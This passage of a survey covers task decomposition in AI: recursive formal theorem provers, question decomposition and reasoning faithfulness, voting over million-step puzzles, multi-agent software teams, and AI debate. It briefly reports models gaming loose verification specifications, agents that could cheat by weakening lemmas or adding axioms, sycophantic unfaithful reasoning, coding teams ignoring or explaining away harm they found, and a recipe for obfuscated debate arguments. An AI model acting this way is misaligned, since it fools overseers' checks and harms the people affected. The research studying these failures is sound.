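With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner, Hilbert proved all but two of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a collection of school-level competition problems. Its prover alone proved 74.6% with four attempts per problem and 92.2% with 8,192. The difference was much larger on PutnamBench, which is drawn from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. Hilbert solved 462 of 660 problems there, while the prover alone had solved 86 of 644. These comparisons favour Hilbert because it also had a second, more capable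 model and could make thousands of calls on a hard problem. On miniF2F, most of the benefit of recursion came from the first two levels of splitting, which were enough to reach 98.4%, and a third level added almost nothing.

The choice of reasoner mattered far more than the choice of prover. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Hilbert solved only 88 PutnamBench problems, about as many as the prover could solve alone. Replacing the prover with a much smaller one lowered the miniF2F score by less than one percentage point. The reasoner also corrects errors and writes some of the proofs, so its importance is not due only to its skill at splitting problems into subgoals. Still, the loop helped little on hard problems without a model that could write good sketches.

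### Sharing lemmas between branches

LEAP uses one general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for every job. It keeps all its goals and sketches in one AND-OR graph. If two branches need the same lemma, LEAP proves it once. A sketch can also include lemmas that it doesn't need but that may help later.

LEAP proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, with two runs allowed per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone proved none of them in 128 single attempts at each. Kung and colleagues also tested parts of the system on 60 olympiad-style problems, split evenly between a Basic set and an Advanced set. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

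| Method | Basic set | Advanced set |
|---|---|---|
| 128 single attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| One attempt, corrected up to 20 times | 36.6% | not given |
| Splitting without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| Splitting with shared lemmas | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Each set has only 30 problems, so sharing lemmas accounts for three more solutions in the Basic set and five in the Advanced set. Of those five, two were in algebra, two in number theory and one in geometry. LEAP solved two of the eight Advanced combinatorics problems with or without sharing.

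Sharing saves LEAP from proving the same lemma twice, and it also lets the model see goals and lemmas from other branches when it plans a proof. Kung and colleagues didn't separate the two effects. If the extra information accounts for much of the gain, the strictest form of factored cognition gives up something useful. But LEAP mostly shares exact statements, which a worker can use without reading their proofs.

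In another test, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct informal proof didn't change how many problems it solved in 128 attempts. So its main difficulty was writing a long formal proof without mistakes, and the loop's splitting may have helped mainly with that. For one part of a problem posed by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, LEAP turned about 20 pages of informal argument into more than 5,000 lines of Lean.

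LEAP can also find its own arguments, whereas the contributors who formalised the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem started from a finished proof. It solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős without a reference proof or web search, although another AI system had already solved all nine. But whenever LEAP splits a goal, one model is given the entire goal. The plan for the theorem therefore comes from a model that has read the whole problem, not from workers who each know a small part.

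### Splits that go in circles

Lean can confirm that a set of lemmas is sufficient to prove a theorem, but not that the lemmas are easier to prove than the theorem. Davis illustrates the form of a sketch with a theorem P(n) and two lemmas, one that Q(n) holds and one that Q(n) implies P(n). Lean accepts this sketch for any Q. If Q(n) is 1 = 1, the second lemma is as hard to prove as the theorem. If Q is the same as P, the first lemma is the theorem.

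LEAP fell into this trap on Putnam problem A5 when Kung and colleagues turned off one of its components. It had to prove that two collections of permutations, A and B, have the same number of members. Its sketch reduced this goal to a lemma that wrote out the definitions of A and B and equated two ways of counting. To prove that lemma, its next sketch replaced the written-out definitions with A and B and assumed another lemma, which was identical to the original goal except for its name.

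Both sketches were valid, since each goal followed from the lemma below it. LEAP treated the last lemma as new and repeated the cycle until it used up its budget. Lean would never have accepted this circular argument as a proof, because no lemma can depend on itself, so the loop only wasted work.

A program can detect some circular reasoning by comparing text. Comparing each lemma only with the goal directly above it would have missed this case, because the repetition was two levels down. Comparing each lemma with every goal above it would have caught the repetition, but not if the lemma had been worded differently. LEAP's missing component was a reviewer, a language model that judges whether the proposed lemmas are relevant, make the problem easier and offer a plausible route to a proof. If the reviewer rejects a split, LEAP looks for another.

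LEAP solved A5 within two runs with the reviewer, but failed in all eight runs without it. This comparison covers only one problem, which Kung and colleagues chose because it was among the hardest. If LEAP's true success rate on A5 were one in five with or without a reviewer, eight failures in a row would happen about 17% of the time. The circular sketches are better evidence that the reviewer is useful, because they show a specific mistake it is meant to prevent.

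A sketch by GPT-5 in Davis's paper comes close to the same mistake. The theorem is that for every n there is a prime larger than n, and the sketch follows Euclid's proof. It has five unproved parts:

- There is a number equal to the product of all primes up to n.
- The same statement again.
- The number one above that product has a prime divisor.
- Any such divisor is larger than n.
- For every n there is a prime larger than n.

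The last part is the theorem itself, and the sketch's final line uses only that part. Lean would accept the line even if the other four parts were irrelevant to the theorem. If the prover receives the two facts about prime divisors as assumptions, the last part is a short exercise. Otherwise, it is the original problem. Davis's program is meant to pass on the relevant context, so the sketch may well be usable. But we can't tell from a subgoal's wording alone whether it is easier than the whole theorem.

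### The hardest lemma in a split

*Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to choose between ways of splitting a goal into lemmas. Its system, Quarry, works in Rocq and first gives each goal to the automatic prover CoqHammer. If CoqHammer fails, a language model proposes up to eight splits, and Rocq discards those whose lemmas don't imply the goal. Quarry then ranks the rest with the formula and commits to the highest-ranked one. By default it never tries a second split of the same goal, so one bad choice can make the whole attempt fail.

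One of their examples is about a network in which no point has more than n neighbours, and a point v has exactly n. The theorem implies that deleting another point x that isn't a neighbour of v leaves the maximum number of neighbours at n. CoqHammer couldn't prove this. GPT-5.2 wrote eight complete proofs, and Rocq rejected them all. Each had a sound outline, which was to show that the new maximum is at most n and at least n. But the model relied on lemmas that didn't exist, left gaps, and in seven proofs used a "≤" sign that Rocq interpreted as comparing the wrong kind of number.

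Quarry's split followed the same outline but stated the missing facts as lemmas. Three were that deleting a point can't raise the maximum, that v keeps all its neighbours, and that the maximum is at least the number of neighbours of any one point. A fourth described which points are neighbours after the deletion. Some of these lemmas needed splitting again, and the finished proof had 12 goals.

To rank the splits, Quarry estimates how hard each lemma will be for CoqHammer. It uses 28 simple measurements, such as the length of the goal and the number of assumptions, with weights learned from earlier successes and failures on 200 goals in other projects. A split's score is that of its hardest lemma. In the network example, the winning split scored 0.51. Quarry rejected another that scored 0.89 because one of its lemmas needed an induction that CoqHammer couldn't do.

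Splits are ranked by their hardest lemma because failing to prove one lemma ruins the whole split. Suppose one split has lemmas of difficulty 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and another has two lemmas of difficulty 0.5. Ranking by the average favours the first split, even though its 0.9 lemma may be impossible for CoqHammer. Ranking by the sum favours the second, but it penalises splits with many parts. A third split with eight lemmas of difficulty 0.2 would have a sum of 1.6 and rank last, even if CoqHammer could easily prove all eight.

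Zhang and colleagues tested these options on 100 theorems from varied Rocq projects, 100 from a project to verify a graph algorithm, and 58 problems translated from the verification of Rust programs. They used GPT-5.2 and allowed ten minutes per theorem.

| Version of Quarry | Varied projects | Graph algorithm | Rust programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by the hardest lemma | 55% | 52% | 16% |
| Ranks by the sum | 53% | 51% | 14% |
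| Ranks by the average | 50% | 49% | 10% |
| Doesn't rank | 51% | 49% | 12% |
| Doesn't use CoqHammer | 41% | 23% | 9% |

Some of these margins are very small. Out of 258 theorems, ranking by the hardest lemma proved four more than ranking by the sum. The results come from single runs, and when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test three times with a cheaper model, the scores on each set of 100 theorems varied by two or three points. The comparison between ranking rules is somewhat more reliable than that variation suggests, because the researchers applied all three rules to the same recorded splits. But ranking by the sum might still do better on a new set of splits.

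There is also an argument for the sum, because a long list of fairly easy lemmas is risky too. If a split has eight lemmas, each with a 90% chance of success, and the failures are independent, all eight succeed only 43% of the time. The evidence against the average is a little stronger, since ranking by it did no better than not ranking at all.

CoqHammer made a much larger difference. Running it once on each whole theorem and leaving the rest to the language model recovered only part of the loss, with scores of 49%, 40% and 9%. CoqHammer was therefore most useful on the small goals that splitting produced. Proposing several splits for each goal helped more than ranking them. Quarry proved 77 theorems with one proposed split per goal, 107 with eight unranked proposals, and 116 when the eight were ranked. Much of the benefit probably came from Rocq's check, which discards invalid splits before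 Quarry spends time on them.

### Proofs with no obvious place to split

Quarry usually fails on proofs that consist of one long sequence of steps. A proof may require rewriting an expression 30 times before the proof splits into cases, with each step depending on the exact form the previous step produced. Stating the expression reached after 15 steps as a lemma would in principle halve the sequence, but finding that expression requires doing the first 15 steps. CLAM had similar difficulty planning ahead.

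Proofs about programs often need an invariant, a statement that remains true each time a loop repeats. For a program that adds up a list, the invariant might be that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. The proof can be split into subgoals only once someone has stated the invariant. It is then easy to check that the invariant holds at the start, that each step preserves it and that it gives the right answer at the end. Quarry solved only nine of the 58 Rust problems, and most of the nine needed just one key invariant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty in the solved problems lay more in finding the invariant than in building a deep tree of lemmas.

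Quarry also can't learn from its failures within a proof. It collects its proposals for a goal before trying any of them, so if all eight share a mistake, it can't request a different kind of split.

*ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does revise its splits. It proves lemmas about real-time scheduling, the theory of whether a computer will finish its tasks by their deadlines. A main agent splits a lemma and gives each part to another agent, which returns either a proof or a report on why it failed and what information was missing. The main agent can then change the split while keeping the parts already proved. These reports partly serve the purpose that critics served in CLAM, although a language model now has to interpret them.

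The main agent was fairly good at identifying the broad steps of a proof, especially with hints from a person, but its detailed splits were often too coarse for the other agents. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote rules for splitting proofs, based on their own experience with Rocq. One rule is to create a separate subgoal for putting an expression into the exact form that a later lemma requires. They also tried having a model derive such rules from records of earlier proof attempts, but the results were poor. They suspect that the model couldn't connect a failure late in a proof with the split that had caused it. This is the credit assignment problem that critics of factored cognition found in firms, although the agents here had no interests of their own to protect.

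Handing parts of a proof to separate agents also creates opportunities to cheat. An agent could change the statement of the lemma, weaken a definition or add an axiom, and Rocq might still accept the file. ProsaBuddy therefore lets each agent edit only its own part, forbids commands that add axioms or definitions, and checks at the end that the original lemma hasn't changed.

Such checks don't help if the original statement is too weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs that a verifier would accept. Their average score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models achieved some of that gain by exploiting loose specifications instead of writing the intended programs.

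Tan also built a recursive system for verified programs in Lean. On a pilot set, its success rate was 69.2%, compared with 46.2% when the model only corrected its errors. On a larger collection, it solved 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved. Early results on tasks from a real cryptography library were weak. Splitting seems to work less well for large software projects, where even stating one part may depend on many definitions from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about scheduling, where the full statement of a lemma can be several hundred lines long, compared with at most 20 for a Putnam problem.

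### Whether strong models still need subgoals

This loop is useful because the models in these studies couldn't write long formal proofs in one go. In *MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each failed to solve any of the 2025 Putnam problems, with 32 attempts per problem. Instead of starting again after a failed attempt, a model can split the problem into subgoals or use the error messages to correct its proof.

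MechMath combines the two. It starts with a complete proof and corrects it for several rounds. If errors remain, it finds the innermost step that fails and replaces it with a gap. It then runs Lean again, because one mistake can cause dozens of further error messages. It repeats this until Lean accepts everything except the gaps. Each gap becomes a subgoal, so the subgoals depend on where the proof failed rather than on a plan made beforehand.

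This method can turn any bad proof into a list of subgoals, so it needs a safeguard against endless splitting. If a subgoal produces a copy of itself, MechMath goes back to trying a direct proof, and it stops after enough failures.

Qiu and colleagues compared three methods on the first four Putnam problems, allowing up to 128 model calls per problem. Starting over after each failure solved none, repeated correction solved three, and MechMath solved all four. On A1, the easiest, correction and MechMath took about the same time and money. On A4, correction took more than eight and a half hours and cost $56, while MechMath took less than two hours and cost $20. Four problems are too few for a reliable success rate, but splitting clearly helped more on the long proofs. MechMath also solved all four with GPT-5.5 in place of Gemini, but Qiu and colleagues don't report how GPT-5.5 did without splitting.

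An agent can also decide when to split a goal. Numina-Lean-Agent, a general coding agent with access to Lean, has no fixed loop and no graph of goals, yet it too proved all 12 Putnam problems. It took 3,889 minutes in total, compared with 822 for LEAP, but the two systems used different models, and Numina spent more than half its time on problem A5.

Kung and colleagues compared LEAP and Numina more directly on their Basic set. With Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, LEAP solved 83.3% and Numina 43.3%. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model and Gemini as a discussion partner, LEAP solved 90.0% and Numina 76.7%. The explicit graph made much less difference when the two models were used together, although LEAP had little room left to improve. The Gemini-only result may also be unfair to Numina, because Kung and colleagues had to adapt it to run on a single model.

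Removing the fixed loop changed who decided when to state a lemma, but Numina's proofs still contain many lemmas. Qiu and colleagues counted 77 in its proof of A5 and an average of 17 in its other Putnam proofs. On the scheduling proofs, which are longer and less familiar to language models, ProsaBuddy, which delegates explicitly, did significantly better than OpenCode, the general coding agent on which Liu and colleagues had built it.

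The newest models named in the Lean comparisons are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and considerably stronger ones existed by December 2026. It is an open question whether those stronger models would still gain from a fixed loop. The model that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 worked from a written plan, so even a very capable system divided a proof of that size into parts. For shorter proofs, the results with Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that strong models will increasingly choose their own subgoals, and that a fixed loop will mainly save time and money.

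## Language models given isolated steps of a task

Proof assistants usually can't check a language model's work outside formal mathematics, so an overseer may have to rely on the reasoning the model writes down. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model may instead choose an answer because the user seems to favour it, then write an argument that never mentions the user.

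*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tests whether splitting a question into subquestions helps. One example is whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon Great Dane, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the usual method, called chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then answers. In factored decomposition, the model writes subquestions, such as how big a Great Dane is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is. Separate calls to the model answer these without seeing the original question, and the model then combines the answers. In an intermediate method, the model also writes subquestions but answers them all in one context.

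The table gives the results for 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model related to Claude 1.3.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

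Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points under normal conditions. But when the user suggested a wrong answer, it was the most accurate of the three methods, at 72.6% compared with 64.7% for chain of thought. The user's opinion can't affect a call whose context leaves it out, although it can still affect how the model writes the subquestions and combines the answers. When the bias instead came from worked examples whose correct answers were all "A", the three methods did about equally well.

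The test with inserted mistakes is harder to interpret. The researchers had the model add a mistake to one step and then rewrite everything after it. If the final answer stayed the same, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and recovered. A method whose answers change more often relies more on its stated steps, so a wrong step also harms it more.

Some of the lost accuracy probably came from the model splitting questions badly. It sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, and then asked them again instead of rewording them. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* by checking every split by hand. For example, to find which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, a model lists the founding members, names their capitals,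 then picks the northernmost.

Madhwal and colleagues gave 1,433 such questions to nine models. Answering the parts in separate calls greatly helped the smaller models, and raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on one set of questions from 31.7% to 61.0%. But GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest models in the study, each did worse on five of the six sets, even though the questions were split correctly. Splitting was still useful for finding these models' errors, because a direct answer was much more likely to be wrong when it differed from the one reached through subquestions. The study measured accuracy and agreement, not faithfulness, so it doesn't settle whether splitting still makes the reasoning of newer models more faithful.

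### A million moves, one per call

Small error rates matter much more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will make its first mistake after about 100 steps on average. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) chose a task that allows no mistakes, the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually write out the solution for five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

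The MAKER system makes separate calls to a language model for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns a move and the resulting position, which both go into the next prompt.

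MAKER repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. To see how much this helps, suppose that each vote is correct with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any series of votes in which the correct answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it must contain w + k correct ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping every vote gives a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The original series is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. The odds that the correct answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and its probability of winning is

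1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The run succeeds only if the correct answer wins the vote at every step, so the chance that the whole run succeeds is the chance that the correct answer wins a single step, raised to the power 1,048,575. If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.99, adding one vote to the lead required to win makes a wrong step about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of a perfect run |
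|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. But each call must handle only a small part of the task. If each call had to produce 500 moves, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, fewer than 1% of the answers would be entirely correct, and the system would need a huge number of calls before several of them matched.

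The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model. They calculated from its error rate on a sample of steps that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. The formula requires fewer than about one wrong vote in 275 for this. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This was a single run, which can't establish a success rate, but the voting records support the calculation. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the first three rounds, as the theory predicts.

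### What MAKER was given

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, the split into single moves, and a complete description of the state. Together these remove nearly all the difficulties that dependencies caused earlier planners. After 500,000 moves, a worker needs to know only where the disks are and which one moved last, and this fits in a few short lists. A Relay player at Ought who inherited half-finished code had no such summary.

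The strategy also determines every move, so a short conventional program could solve the puzzle. The researchers acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably, not whether they can work out what to do. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about how much execution errors matter once somebody has split a task well, but it provides very little evidence about finding a good split. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* that a model that has to split a task itself may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones.

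In a preliminary experiment that went a little further, some model calls proposed ways to break a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this on the parts. With enough votes, it multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time. Multiplication is still a favourable case, because schoolchildren learn a way to split it that always works.

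### When the votes share a mistake

The voting formula assumes that errors in votes on the same step are independent. Before the full run, the researchers collected two answers for each of 10,000 random steps and found no step where both were wrong. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent.

MAKER reduces these shared mistakes by discarding any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and asking again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model wrongly concluded that it had three legal moves when the rules allowed only one, and went back and forth until it ran out of space. An earlier version tried to repair bad formatting instead, but this let in more shared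 mistakes, because a model that gets the format wrong has often made other errors too.

One step still took 18 votes. Disk 2 was on top of a peg with disk 14 at the bottom, but some answers treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The correct answer eventually won. If most votes had contained this mistake, requiring a larger lead would have made the correct answer less likely to win. With p = 0.4, it wins 23% of the time at k = 3 and less than 2% of the time at k = 10, and a single step like this is enough to ruin a run of any length.

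Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, a player swaps a row of n red checkers with a row of n blue ones by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 195 when n = 13. As in MAKER, each call received the strategy and the current position and returned one move. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most steps, but from n = 12 it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Voting until one move led by three votes failed beyond n = 11, and more votes wouldn't have helped because the calls kept returning the same wrong move.

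The models usually chose the right move but then wrote down the new position incorrectly. o4-mini tended to leave out a checker when a red one joined a long row of red checkers, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker to a long blue row. Disks in the Towers of Hanoi have individual numbers, which probably makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but didn't test it. They also left out MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious answers, although it is unclear whether that rule would catch a short, confident mistake.

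Their own system, LEAD, restores some of the context that single-step calls remove. If the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD keeps only the predictions that match the moves already made, then takes a vote on the next move. This helps because a model that fails on a step when it comes first can often get that step right as part of a longer sequence. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles at n = 13, using nearly five times as many tokens as voting alone. Splitting the task into the smallest possible steps did not work best here, even though each call had all the information it needed.

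The two puzzles seem to differ in the kind of error they produce. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also gave models an explicit algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi and found that their failures fitted an accumulation of small random errors, the kind voting can remove. For systematic errors, Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining different models, because the models they tested had trouble with largely different steps. This may not work as well on other tasks. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three models to decide how forecasting questions had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time if their errors were independent. But the Llama model was also wrong in 77% of the cases where the DeepSeek model was wrong.

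### Splitting work on a phone

Puzzles have a state that is easy to write down, unlike most work on a computer. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that operates Android phones, for example by adding contacts or calendar entries. A planner breaks the request into ordered subgoals. Other agents record what is on the screen, decide what to do, carry out the actions and track which subgoals are finished. If a subgoal fails, the planner can make a new plan.

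On 90 tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, the system succeeded 79.4% of the time. A single agent doing all the work, with the system's other features kept, succeeded 53.3% of the time. On 62 much shorter tasks from another benchmark, the divided system succeeded 70.2% of the time and the single agent 78.2%. That difference could be due to chance, but the divided system cost $0.63 per task instead of $0.38. The greater benefit on longer tasks fits the results for theorem provers, where splitting helped most with long proofs.

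Most of the authors work for Minitap, the company that makes the system, so an independent test might show a smaller benefit. The system is also far from factored cognition, because it mainly divides the work by role, and the agent that decides what to do sees the history of earlier decisions and their results. Replacing the model in that role with a much smaller one cut the success rate to 10%, while replacing the models in all the other roles made no significant difference. So splitting the work made most of the roles easy enough for a weak model, but deciding what to do still needed a strong one.

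### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Meyerson and colleagues expect that splitting tasks into small steps will make AI systems safer as well as more reliable. A model given only one narrow step is easier to audit and has fewer opportunities to work with other models towards something harmful. But some harms appear only when the steps are combined, and models given narrow steps may not check for them.

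*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that built the same software. In one task, a program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A manager agent divided the program into eight modules and gave each one to a different coding agent. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

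Single agents gave more weight to catching sepsis than teams did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from its members' capability or from its results on another task.

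Srinivasan and colleagues propose that the cause is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real records, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. Agents in teams that did discover this were less likely to fix it, and more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Among runs that matched on whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference was only four points.

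This is good evidence for the explanation in the sepsis task, but another Claude model labelled these behaviours from the agents' transcripts after being told how each run turned out, which may have influenced its labels. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close it, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Telling every coder they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program also failed. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, worked better. On average, this raised the sepsis score by 26 points over an ordinary team. Having the manager write a safety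 specification for everyone raised it by 15 points, though less consistently, and doing both raised it by 32. The specification seems to have made the agents more cautious within their own modules, but it didn't lead to more testing.

The combination was also the most reliable remedy in the recommender task. A similar combination worked for teams writing consulting proposals, where an independent ethics lead had authority over the other agents. All the agents were Claude models, so teams built from other companies' models may respond differently.

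A safety lead can do this job only by looking at and changing everyone's work, which the stricter versions of factored cognition don't allow. Without a safety lead, whoever splits the task would have to make testing the finished program a separate subtask and decide in advance who must act on the result.

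## Debates about arguments too large to check in full

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a way to judge arguments too long for a person to check in full. Two AI systems take opposite sides on a claim, a human judge picks the winner, and developers train both systems on the judge's decisions.

In recursive debate, one debater supports the claim with a few subclaims. The other picks the subclaim it thinks is wrong, and the first supports that one with smaller subclaims. They repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to settle. If every claim has four subclaims and the debate goes ten levels deep, the full argument ends in about a million small claims, but the judge settles only one. In Ought's step-by-step evaluations, by contrast, people had to judge every step.

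*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a debate about a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces what the function does, and the critic objects to the step that calls a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

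### The original hope

The 2018 proposal included a proof that, with ideal debaters, a judge working in polynomial time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means the work grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE limits only memory, so solving one of its problems directly may take exponentially long.

A board game shows how a judge can settle a question without checking the full argument. Suppose a game lasts 100 moves, with ten choices at each, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to play the game. In a debate, the debater who answers yes plays first against the one who answers no. If both play perfectly, the one who is right wins, and the judge has to follow only one game.

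The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, a debater may correctly claim that the first player can force a win and still lose by missing the winning move. Researchers did not expect real AI systems to play perfectly, but they hoped that a system able to solve a problem would also know which part of an opponent's argument to attack. If so, a person could trust a tree of reasoning as large as HCH after seeing a single path through it.

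### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests of this hope with human debaters and judges. The questions were about physics, including one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one much easier physics question wrong, so they probably couldn't work out the answers themselves.

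Barnes and Christiano changed the rules several times to stop dishonest tactics. Some debaters, for example, made a vague statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The new rules let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, so debaters had to settle their meaning in advance.

Researchers studying debate found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false claim with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false and that some step must therefore be wrong, but each time the argument split into branches, the debater couldn't tell which one contained the error.

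Honest arguments could look much the same. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the tree was filled in, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. At the bottom of these trees, the debaters' estimates of how likely a claim was to be true differed by at most about four percentage points. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

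As far as the researchers could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. But they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so the study is better evidence that the problem arises naturally than of how common it is.

### A recipe for obfuscation

To build such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that supports the answer they have to defend. The subclaim should be likely to be true if that answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then supports the subclaim with another one chosen in the same way, and repeats this many times.

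Formal logic gives an exact version. Suppose the debater has to defend a false claim F, and neither side can settle whether a statement A is true. The debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. Together these claims imply F. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, but neither side can tell which, because neither can settle A.

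To defend A, the debater picks another unsettled statement, B, and makes two more claims:

- If B is true, then A is true.
- If the claim above is true, then A is true.

If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The debater can split the claim "if A, then F" in the same way. After 20 rounds of splitting, the argument has 2²⁰ (about a million) claims at the bottom, and exactly one is false.

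Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal either factor, and finding one is much harder. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater only has to rule out factors in that range. The debater picks some X in the range and makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none from X up to the square root.

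The two claims can't both be true. With a small number, it is easy to see which is false. The square root of 91 is about 9.5. If X is 5, the claim that 91 has no factors from 5 to 9 is false, because 7 divides 91. With RSA-2048, the honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but not which. A debater who could always pick the false claim could keep halving the range and find a factor after about a thousand choices.

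The honest debater can offer a proof that the test for primes is reliable, but the dishonest one can reply that this proof must also contain a mistake they can't locate. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in such a proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. In the physics debates, they saw no obvious difference like this in how hard the mistakes would be to find.

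### One flaw in a million steps

A judge who can't rely on the debaters to find the flaw can check steps at random. If an argument has a million steps, one of them wrong, and the judge checks a thousand, the chance of finding the flaw is 0.1%. A 50% chance would take half a million checks.

Random checks work much better on an argument that fails only if many steps are wrong. Suppose the conclusion of a million-step argument can be false only if at least 10,000 steps are wrong. If the conclusion is false, checking a thousand random steps will find a wrong one more than 99.99% of the time.

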